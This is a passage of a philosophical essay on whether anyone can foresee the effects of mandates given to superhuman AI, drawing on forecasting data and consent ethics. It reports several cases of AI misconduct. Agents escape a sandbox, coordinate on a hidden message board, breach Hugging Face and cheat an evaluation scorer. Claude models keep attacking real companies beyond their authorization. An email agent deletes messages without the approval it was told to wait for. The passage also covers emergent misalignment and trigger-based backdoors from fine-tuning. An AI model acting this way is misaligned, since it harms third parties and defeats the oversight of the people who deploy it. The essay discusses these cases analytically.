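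As the gap widens, the weaker player can therefore predict the result more accurately but the moves less accurately. The formula's only input is *d*, so people can use it without knowing any moves, but they can't learn from it which moves will be played.

### What the forecast depends on

People can make this forecast because they know the stronger player's goal, how good it is at achieving it, and the rules it must follow. All of this was clear for Deep Blue, but much of it is doubtful for a system with a broad mandate.

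A chess player can expect to lose to a much stronger opponent only if the opponent is trying to win. Deep Blue's programmers wrote that goal into it, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody knows how to do this with general systems, which acquire whatever goals they have during training. They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. It gets very good at this, but when it is released into the world with access to red paint, it paints the ground red, because it learned to prefer red ground. Its behavior in training is equally consistent with both goals. A principal who says "we know what it wants, so we know what it will do" is therefore assuming the goal they needed to predict.

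Evidence of competence also has limits. An Elo rating comes from earlier games under the same rules, whereas a mandate may run for years in conditions nobody has seen before. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far a record of good performance supports predictions about a new environment. Their assumptions favour the observer, who sees all the system's decisions in one environment and their results. They also assume that the system has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions there and always picks the option it expects to work best. The observer then tries to rule out at least one decision the system might make in a changed environment.

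Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. In the original population, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit the original data exactly. Under one, A would work for 20 per cent of the new patients and B for 80 per cent. Under the other, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The AI may have learned either model, so nobody can tell from its record which treatment it will choose.

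Bellot and colleagues then prove that an observer who knows exactly what has changed can sometimes rule out a decision, and that a record from several environments makes this easier. They also prove that if the observer knows only that some part of the environment has changed, no record, however long, is enough to rule out even one decision. The same is true if the system's real goal may be unrelated to the goal that people observed. A known correlation between the two goals restores some information.

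The ten-year pension mandate is closer to the unknown change. The trustees have the system's returns in past markets, but by year ten its votes will have altered the industries it invests in, and nobody can say how. The trustees will learn some things along the way, and Bellot and colleagues show that even partial data about the new environment can make the system more predictable. Their limits on prediction also apply only to someone who watches a system's behaviour, so engineers who can study its inner workings might do better.

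### Politics and markets have no complete set of rules

Rules matter to the forecast because they limit what the stronger player can do. A reference entry titled *logical game* describes "logical chess", which takes place in an imaginary universe the size of a chessboard, where the rules of chess are the laws of physics. Real chess allows other ways to win, and Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of them, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, and switching the pieces while nobody is looking.

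The entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to a given intelligence, to the extent that the intelligence cannot search through all the best strategies and the domain's known workings do not set absolute limits on what can happen. The real world is at the rich end of this scale, and logical tic-tac-toe is at the other. Ordinary people already play that game perfectly, so even a superintelligence could not surprise them at it.

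In a rich domain, an agent may be cognitively uncontainable, which means that people cannot think of all the options it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a strong form, in which the agent knows facts that people don't, so they would not recognize its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. The entry compares people facing such an agent to people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over the walls, but if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not see why it would work, because they lack the facts that explain it. An agent can surprise people without being more capable than them overall, by searching through options that humans find hard to search.

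Politics and markets are rich domains. Company law fixes how many votes a share carries, but no rule lists all the ways to influence a vote's outcome. The pension system might sell a stake so that another investor gains control of a board, or publish an analysis that deters a bidder. Smaller funds might copy its votes, which would give it more influence than its shares carry.

People in a market react to what they expect to happen, which limits what even the system can foresee. Brcic and Yampolskiy report proofs that nobody can predict perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs, and that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy whose members know its forecasting program. A superhuman system may foresee the effects of a merger much better than any economist, but it cannot foresee everything.

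Rich domains have some known limits. Yampolskiy quotes the reply that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. The trustees know that the system cannot vote shares the fund has no right to vote, or pay pensions with money the fund doesn't have. These limits rule out some outcomes but leave a very large number possible.

The table below compares Deep Blue with the three example mandates.

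| | Deep Blue | One person's mail | Pension fund and votes | Next AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal people set | Win the game | Keep the letters the owner would want to see | Clear for returns, vague for votes | A "better" system, which people may define in many ways |
| Evidence of competence | Earlier games under the same rules | A trial on old mail | Returns in past markets | Work on earlier, weaker systems |
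| Limits on its actions | The rules of chess | It may only file, flag or discard | Law and the terms of the mandate, with many gaps | Few that bear on what the new system learns to do |

### The result and the side effects

Principals can foresee the result they asked for better than anything else, because the system selects its actions to produce that result. If the trustees know that the system is competent and pursues returns, they can expect good returns without knowing any of its trades. But the system does not select its actions for their effects on the shipping industry, so its competence gives the trustees no reason to expect any particular effect on that industry.

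Suppose a thousand plans would all earn the return the trustees want. If the trustees know the system will pick one of them, they know what the return will be. They know what will happen to the shipping industry only if all thousand plans affect it in much the same way. A more capable system can find more plans that work, including some that no human would have thought of. The trustees can therefore forecast the return better, but the range of possible side effects probably gets wider.

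A chess player facing a much stronger opponent is in the same position. They know they will lose, but not which of their pieces will be left at the end. This uncertainty is harmless in chess because the pieces do not matter once the game is over, but people work for and depend on the companies in the pension fund's portfolio.

Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world and that most of them have negative side effects. He does not show the second part, but the problem for the trustees arises even if side effects are good as often as bad, as long as they vary from plan to plan.

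People can foresee some side effects. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes a definition of the control problem according to which a superintelligent system might take control of physical resources, because doing so helps with many tasks. Anyone who accepts this has predicted a side effect without knowing the system's plan. Other effects come from the delegation itself, whatever the system decides. The trustees' advisers could tell them that the fund's investment staff would leave or lose their skills, without having to predict any trades.

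The third premise is therefore false if it means that nobody can foresee any downstream effects. It is much more plausible as a claim about specific effects, such as which companies will dominate an industry or which town will lose its main employer.

The trustees could try to include some side effects in what they ask for, for example by requesting healthy competition as well as good returns. They could then expect more competition, because the system would take it into account. But they can only ask for things they have thought of and can describe, and they would have to choose a measure of competition, which might not capture what they care about. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing a system's hard-wired goal would solve the prediction problem. But it would not be enough to predict downstream effects unless the goal covered everything that people care about.

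Arbital points out that whoever approves the design of a more intelligent successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. This difficulty would arise twice if a laboratory's managers gave an AI system the mandate to build the next one. The managers could not predict the actions of the system they approved, and that system could not predict the actions of the new system it made design choices for.

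### Checking a decision instead of foreseeing it

A defender of superhuman mandates can reply that principals do not have to foresee decisions if they can check them. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A chess player who would never have thought of sacrificing the queen can verify that the sacrifice forces checkmate once someone shows them the moves.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) uses an example like this to describe the ideal explanation, which would prove that the decision was correct. But he thinks a superintelligence could not explain all its decisions this way. Some accurate explanations would be too complex for any human to understand, which he calls incomprehensibility. He also argues that no explanation of certain decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and he calls this unexplainability.

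His example is a system that approves mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would not be very useful. An explanation based on the two most important would be easy to follow but inaccurate, since the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark his versions of both claims as unproven, because his arguments assume that an explanation has to be a proof.

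Mathematicians can now check some proofs that are too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with help from the company's AI model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematical proofs. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that the proof has no gaps.

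The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They had run the proof through several independent checkers, some written in different programming languages. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

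Checking a proof by computer is a good answer to the worry about explanations that are too long to read, because it gives people strong reasons to accept the conclusion even though nobody has followed the whole argument. But the method depends on features that few mandates share. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians agree on what it means. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. The rules of inference are fixed, and nobody has to act on the result until the checkers have finished.

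Even in mathematics, a check covers only what the checkers were given. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of another AI-generated proof, OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the problem is probably not fatal, but the code does not verify the paper's argument. OpenAI has also withheld its 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, so outside mathematicians cannot check it.

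No comparable check exists for the social effects of a mandate. The trustees would first have to state exactly what they wanted to check, such as that ten years of votes will leave the shipping industry no worse off, and people disagree about what "worse off" means. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that policies on social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false", because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good.

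Even if the trustees agreed on a definition, they would have no axioms from which to deduce how shipowners, regulators and competitors would react. The results of a simulation would depend on assumptions about those reactions. If the trustees waited to observe the reactions, the mergers would already have gone through.

Another option is to make the system justify each vote. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue, with a sketch of a proof, that this gives the system an advantage if its interests differ from those of the people checking it. Several explanations will fit the same vote, and the trustees cannot tell which is true without a full record of the computation. The system could therefore give a harmless reason for a harmful vote, and a better model of the trustees would make that reason more convincing. The trustees would have to know that the system was honest before they could rely on its explanations.

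Partial checks are still useful. Accountants can verify the returns, lawyers can confirm that a vote was legal, and an economist who studies a proposed merger may notice an obvious harm before the fund votes for it. But each checks one thing at a time, and a few companies could end up in control of an industry after hundreds of votes that all looked acceptable.

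## Whether developers and domain experts foresee more

The trustees can ask the engineers who built the system and economists who have studied shipping for decades. If any of them can predict what ten years of votes will do, the third premise of the argument against superhuman mandates, that nobody can grasp such mandates' downstream effects, is false.

### Three kinds of knowledge

To appreciate a mandate fully, a person would need to know how the developers built and trained the system, how the domain in which it acts works, and what the principal's circumstances are, including which losses the principal could not bear. This knowledge is usually spread over several people.

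| | One person's mail | Pension fund and votes | Next AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction of the system | The developer | The developer | The laboratory's engineers, but less and less as the system makes more of the design choices |
| The domain | The owner of the mail | Fund managers, competition lawyers and industry economists, each for a part | The laboratory's researchers, as far as humans can still follow the work |
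| The principal's circumstances | The owner of the mail | The trustees for the fund, each member for their own life | The managers for the company, but nobody for everyone else it may affect |

The owner of the mail knows the domain and their own circumstances, and can probably manage for a week without knowing much about the software. Nobody involved with the pension fund is as well placed.

Developers also know less about their own systems than outsiders might expect. In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay arguing for more support for mathematics, Park (2026) points out that the basic training rule for large language models is very simple, to predict the next piece of text, but it produces complex abilities that the models' creators do not fully understand. Park describes a small network that researchers trained to do modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock.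 When they took it apart, they found that it had turned addition into rotation around a circle, a method its designers had not anticipated. Knowing how they had built the network was not enough to work this out; they also had to recognize the mathematics. Today's leading systems are many orders of magnitude larger.

Domain experts can also be wrong for a long time. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Park, specialists believed him for eighty years, until an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture in May 2026 with tools from a different branch of mathematics. Nine mathematicians published a paper verifying the argument the same day. Although their expertise had not helped the field foresee the result, they could judge it once they had a proof to check, which an economist advising the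 trustees would not have.

People can foresee more by combining what they know. Suppose the developer knows that the pension system tends to favour large mergers, a shipping economist knows that the next one would close one of two ports, and a trustee knows that many of the fund's members work there. No single fact is alarming, but together they mean that the fund may put its own members out of work. Nobody appreciates this until someone has heard all three.

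Medicine depends on the same kind of exchange. A patient who does not know pharmacology talks with a doctor who does not know what the patient fears most, and the patient then decides using what both of them know. The trustees therefore do not have to become engineers. But at least one person with a say in the decision has to combine the relevant knowledge, because an organization can have every relevant fact in its files without anyone in it appreciating what those facts mean for the decision.

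### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Forecasting tournaments give some evidence of how much experts foresee, because participants record their predictions before anyone knows the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included domain experts and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. They made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had been settled, and the two groups had performed about equally well overall. Subject expertise therefore gave no clear advantage over general forecasting skill, although the result does not show how either group compares with ordinary people.

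Both groups have tended to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 per cent. The institute says experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

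The median expert's error of about five years reflects a difference of about three problems. A reader commenting on the results pointed out that the set contained only 15. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while a score of 14 per cent corresponds to about two.

A later survey asked about a broader measure, METR's estimate of the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, which tests AI systems, defines length as the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for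 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

All three groups had been right that the figure would at least double, but it did so more than seven months early. Simply extending the recent trend would have produced a higher forecast. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the length of tasks that systems complete half the time doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. If the 80 per cent figure grew at the same rate, it would double 2.4 times between 20 April and the end of December:

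1.5 hours × 2^2.4 ≈ 7.9 hours

The median expert's 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months instead.

People who follow AI closely have also revised their expectations. The Redwood researcher found two new models significantly better than he had expected, and the next one was also better than he expected. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The term means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

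Still, experts are much better at forecasting overall progress than these misses suggest, and they correctly expected rapid growth. In an informal poll quoted on the prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, METR staff made a careful forecast of this kind, with a good idea of the direction and plenty of room for error about the speed. On average, they gave a 68 per cent chance that by the end of 2026 systems would succeed half the time on tasks longer than 16 hours, and a 29 per cent chance for tasks longer than 32 hours.

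Trends like these resemble chess ratings, which let people predict a winner under Vingean uncertainty about the moves. The trustees can learn from them that the systems available in year five will probably be far more capable than today's, but not which companies such a system will favour. None of the forecasts above concerned the effects of a particular mandate, and there is little reason to think experts would do better on that harder question.

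AI systems may soon forecast better than people. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting skill. Dominus (2026) disputes part of this claim, because on questions taken from prediction markets no forecaster reliably beat the market price they had been given. If there is parity, the best human forecasters can still foresee about as much as the systems can, so they might still be able to meet a foreseeability standard that included everything an AI system can foresee.

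### A training effect that researchers did not expect

Developers might do better at predicting the effects of their own work. The 2025 experiments of Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues are a good test, because the researchers chose the training data themselves. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples that contained only insecure code. As *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts, the model then produced harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

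The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the team discovered the effect by chance. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising different possible results would be. The respondents rated the actual results highly surprising, especially the models' praise of Hitler and hostile statements about humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the respondents did not know the team had already found the effect, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. He called it a "little survey", so it cannot show how many researchers would have guessed correctly, but it is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many will say they knew all along.

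In another version of the experiment, the models wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They were misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. A developer who did not know about the trigger could therefore test such a model at length and find nothing wrong. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes work at Imperial College London in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even extreme sports also caused misalignment, and at higher rates than insecure code did.

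Researchers have since learned a good deal about how to predict and prevent the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-source models and found it consistently in only two. The models learned their training task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict which questions it will later answer badly.

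This is encouraging, but the researchers learned it by studying an effect they had already discovered by accident. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that the effect tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. The managers of an AI laboratory could therefore study a small model carefully and still miss a problem that appears in its larger successor. They might not learn much from a single score either, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that two models can give misaligned answers about equally often and still misbehave in quite different ways.

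### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In three cases from 2026, people who knew a great deal about AI authorized a system to act and did not expect what it did. The most serious began with OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI authorized the models, working as agents, to attempt the ExploitGym exercises on isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work independently and without internet access.

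Instead, in July 2026, they communicated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research and found roughly 1,200 agents using the board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the exercises by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so they could get it to accept those answers. The attack did nothing for their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the answers.

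Some of this was ordinary error that OpenAI could correct. The company did not use its monitoring of the models' written reasoning in these tests, and it believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. People at OpenAI also had warnings. One team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or realize its significance. Much as in the example of the two ports, the people making the decision lacked information that others had.

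A failure on 27 June looks more like a lack of appreciation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. They knew the most important fact but apparently did not grasp how serious it was for their own company. No impairment caused this, so Grisso and Appelbaum would not count it as failed appreciation, but critics of AI mandates worry about this kind of failure.

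Outsiders had foreseen the general danger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about their use. A principal who took this conclusion seriously would have had good reason to watch the agents closely, even without a prediction that hundreds of them would attack another company over a scorer.

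### Anthropic's tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had authorized the models to break into fictional targets in a test environment that an outside partner provided. It expected the environment to be sealed off and told the models they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that neither had noticed.

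The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's systems but continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then reasoned itself into believing again that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three isolated incidents.

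Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and this seems mostly right. Preventing them didn't require superhuman foresight, because someone could have checked for the internet connection and explained the danger to everyone involved in one sentence. Break-ins were also rare. Anthropic found them in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

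But the faulty connection does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. A principal who knows that a system is online can still be wrong about what it will do there.

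Developers also run these tests because they do not know what their models can do, which is the reason Anthropic gives for testing models before release. So it would be odd to require whoever authorizes a test to know the result beforehand. But they need to appreciate that the result may be unpleasant and make sure that the test can contain it, which neither company managed.

### The alignment director's email

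The third case is close to the mildest of the example mandates. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. It had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without waiting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The AI Incident Database states only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails, so the number she lost is less certain.

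Yue had more of the relevant knowledge than almost any other user would. She worked on AI alignment professionally, and she knew her own mail and how much it mattered. But she did not build OpenClaw. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the larger inbox probably made the agent compress its record of the session to save space, which can lose an early instruction. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but had not worked out whether she had missed one.

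She did appreciate the mandate. She knew that the agent might delete things she wanted, which is why she told it to wait. Her mistake was to trust that this instruction would work in a different inbox because it had seemed to work in a trial. The limits that Bellot and colleagues proved apply here in a small way, since good behaviour in one environment did not show what the agent would do in another. She could avoid this next time by giving the agent permission to read mail but not to delete it.

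None of the three cases involved a system that was clearly superhuman at its task, so they cannot show that nobody could appreciate a superhuman mandate. Most of what went wrong also had a fairly simple remedy. But the cases do give a reason to doubt that expertise is enough, because in each one experts relied on a boundary that failed, such as a sealed computer or an instruction to wait. A more capable system would probably be better at finding such weaknesses, and the people in charge would be less likely to think of them all beforehand.

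### At least one person who can appreciate the system

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a standard for human control, mainly with weapons that choose their own targets in mind. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Under the tracing condition, people must be able to trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or use. That person must be able to appreciate the system's capabilities and possible effects, and to see that others may hold them responsible, but not everyone involved has to be an expert.

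The idea comes from philosophical work on moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink while sober, knowing that he would drive and could cause an accident. For the pension fund, the corresponding choice is the trustees' signing of the mandate. They cannot control the system's individual votes in year ten, but they may still be responsible for them if they could appreciate the danger when they signed. If nobody could, the harm cannot be traced back to a choice made by someone able to appreciate the danger.

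Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to groups with the example of an airline pilot. A pilot should check that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of this. If the aircraft fails through no fault of his, the responsibility may lie with one of them. By the same reasoning, a principal can depend on other people's knowledge as long as someone actually has it. With a system that no engineer fully understands, the risk is that nobody does.

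The difficulty of meeting the condition depends on what the person has to appreciate. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, even though they could not predict it, because they knowingly relied on a random process. By the same reasoning, the trustees could be responsible for votes they could not predict, as long as they knew they were relying on an unpredictable system. But a person tossing a coin knows both possible outcomes and what each would mean, while the trustees know only a few of the outcomes their mandate makes possible.

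For current systems, some people probably meet the condition. Yue could appreciate what an agent might do to her inbox. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and acknowledged that agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Anyone there who now authorizes a similar test can appreciate that danger, whether or not they do. Before July, METR's researchers may have been best placed to appreciate it, but the condition requires someone who helped design or run the tests, and they had no part in either.

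For the pension fund and the next AI system, people can meet the appreciation criterion only in general terms. The trustees and their advisers can appreciate that the system may do serious and unexpected harm, but nothing in the forecasting record or the AI companies' experience suggests that anyone could predict that harm in much detail.

The tracing condition is also about responsibility, which is different from whether an authorization is valid. The drunk driver is responsible for the crash, but that does not mean he had any right to take the risk on behalf of the people he hit. Similarly, if the fund's votes close a port, the workers there may be able to name the trustee who should have known better and still have good reason to deny that the trustees could validly authorize those votes.

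## Mandates that change the situation of those who grant them

Appreciation concerns a person's own situation, and the pension trustees judge their mandate against their situation on the day they sign. At that point the fund's staff can still run it, and people make most of the important decisions in the country where its members live. By year ten the trustees' situation may have changed, partly because of the mandate. They may want different things from the fund, and they may have lost the skills they need to review the system's work. So many other organizations may have signed similar mandates that the members retire into a society where people decide much less.

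### Choices that change the chooser

People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that choosing this way is not rational. Her work has brought new attention to such choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

The argument starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person works out the expected value of each option:

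expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Each *p* is the probability of an outcome, and each *v* is how good that outcome would be for the person. A patient considering an ordinary operation can learn the odds from her doctor and roughly imagine life after a success or a failure, so she can fill in the formula, at least approximately.

Paul thinks that some experiences make this impossible, for two reasons:

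- An experience is epistemically transformative if people can find out what it is like only by having it. Someone who has never had a child cannot fill in *v* for parenthood, even if she has looked after many nieces and nephews.
- An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences. A new parent may care much less about a career than before. The *v* she would give each outcome now differs from the one she would give it afterwards, and she does not know which to use.

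The pension mandate could be transformative in both ways. The trustees have never lived under such an arrangement, and ten years of it could change what they want from a fund. For example, they may now think it matters who controls the shipping industry, but after a decade of excellent returns they may no longer care.

Other philosophers think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, distinguishes choices that change a person through a later event, such as parenthood, from choices that change a person by being made. She argues that standard theories can handle the first kind without difficulty. If these critics are right, the trustees can use the formula in principle, but they still need evidence for their estimates.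 Unlike prospective parents, who can ask other parents, a board that grants one of the first superhuman mandates has nobody with relevant experience to consult.

### Consent to psychedelic therapy

Medical ethicists have had to apply Paul's argument to real patients. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) discusses treatments that combine psychotherapy with drugs such as psilocybin and LSD. Patients often report that the boundary between themselves and the world dissolved, an experience that is hard to imagine in advance. Some also come out with different values. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18 per cent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent said for the worse. In a study of treatment for smoking, participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had already tried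 to quit seven times. Those who succeeded often ranked quitting among the least important effects of the treatment.

Jacobs argues that psychedelic therapy poses a different problem from the ordinary uncertainty of medicine. Patients who don't know which of several outcomes will happen can still weigh them against their values, but a patient considering psychedelic therapy doesn't know what one of the outcomes would be like, or which values she would have if it happened. Jacobs calls this a failure of understanding, but he means that patients cannot grasp how the treatment fits their own lives and values. In the terms used for capacity, that is a failure of appreciation on the imaginative reading.

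Jacobs does not conclude that doctors must withhold the treatment. In his view, informed consent gives the doctor permission and helps the patient choose a treatment that matches her values. People can give permission with very little knowledge. Someone who pays 20 dollars to roll a die, without knowing how many sides it has or what the prize is, has made an unwise choice, but it is still their own. The standard is higher in medicine, but Jacobs thinks patients can meet it if doctors warn them about the possible changes and former patients talk to them. He thinks nobody can match such a treatment to their values beforehand, so doctors cannot be required to ensure that patients do.

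In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) replies that many patients can make this match because they know what they want to get away from. A person with severe depression has lived with the condition for years and wants a different outlook on life. She needs to know roughly how likely the treatment is to help or harm her, and how large the benefit or harm might be. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57 per cent of patients responded and 45 per cent went into remission. Two research centres each reported negative symptoms after sessions in 0.9 per cent of participants. He calls these numbers preliminary, but thinks they are good enough for a patient who is suffering badly.

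The reasoning resembles an argument about gender transition that Villiger takes from the philosopher McKinnon. If a person is almost certain to be unhappy without a change, and the change can hardly make things worse, they can rationally choose it without imagining the result or knowing how likely it is to make them happy.

Jacobs and Villiger disagree partly about what statistics can do. Jacobs worries that someone who doesn't want a child, but has one because a survey found that parents are more satisfied, has put the survey above her own wishes. Villiger's depressed patient already wants to escape her illness, and she uses the statistics to judge whether the treatment is a good way to do it. This seems right for her, but the 0.9 per cent figure he relies on counts only negative symptoms, while 5 per cent of participants in the pooled analysis reported worse values. A patient could recover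 from depression without negative symptoms and still become someone she would not have wanted to be.

Villiger also accepts that his argument does not cover everyone. Paul describes a blind saxophonist who has built his career and sense of himself around touch and sound, and is considering surgery that would let him see. He has no bad situation to escape, and the operation might disturb everything he values, so Villiger's argument does not apply to him. Villiger doubts that it applies to most smokers either, since their addiction may not make their lives very bad. The argument is also limited to the kinds of patients that researchers have studied, in carefully controlled trials.

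### A patient's reasons and a society's

A pension fund that pays its members reliably is much like the saxophonist. It may gain from the mandate, but it has a working arrangement to lose. A fund about to become insolvent is closer to the depressed patient, since its trustees know that carrying on will end badly. A society contains people in both positions. Someone with an untreatable disease may want AI systems to take over medical research as soon as possible, while a healthy neighbour who likes things as they are has good reason to wait.

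Even people who agree that they want to escape the present lack the evidence that Villiger's patients have. Those patients can read about hundreds of people who took the drugs before them. No society has handed its main decisions to superhuman AI, so no comparable reports exist. McKinnon's reasoning does not make up for this lack of evidence, because it works only if change can hardly make things worse, and a tolerable society could become much worse.

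For now, Jacobs's account therefore fits a society better than Villiger's does. Handing over decisions would be a leap of faith, which Jacobs allows patients to make with their own lives. But a society that makes such a leap also commits the people who voted against it.

Societies have one advantage over a patient who takes a psychedelic drug because they can go slowly. Villiger notes that a single session can cause a large and lasting change, whereas a new relationship or ordinary psychotherapy changes a person gradually and lets them reconsider along the way. He wants researchers to relax the controls on psychedelic therapy in small steps and stop if the harms begin to outweigh the benefits. A society could delegate in the same way, starting with something like the one-week mail mandate and gathering evidence before going further.

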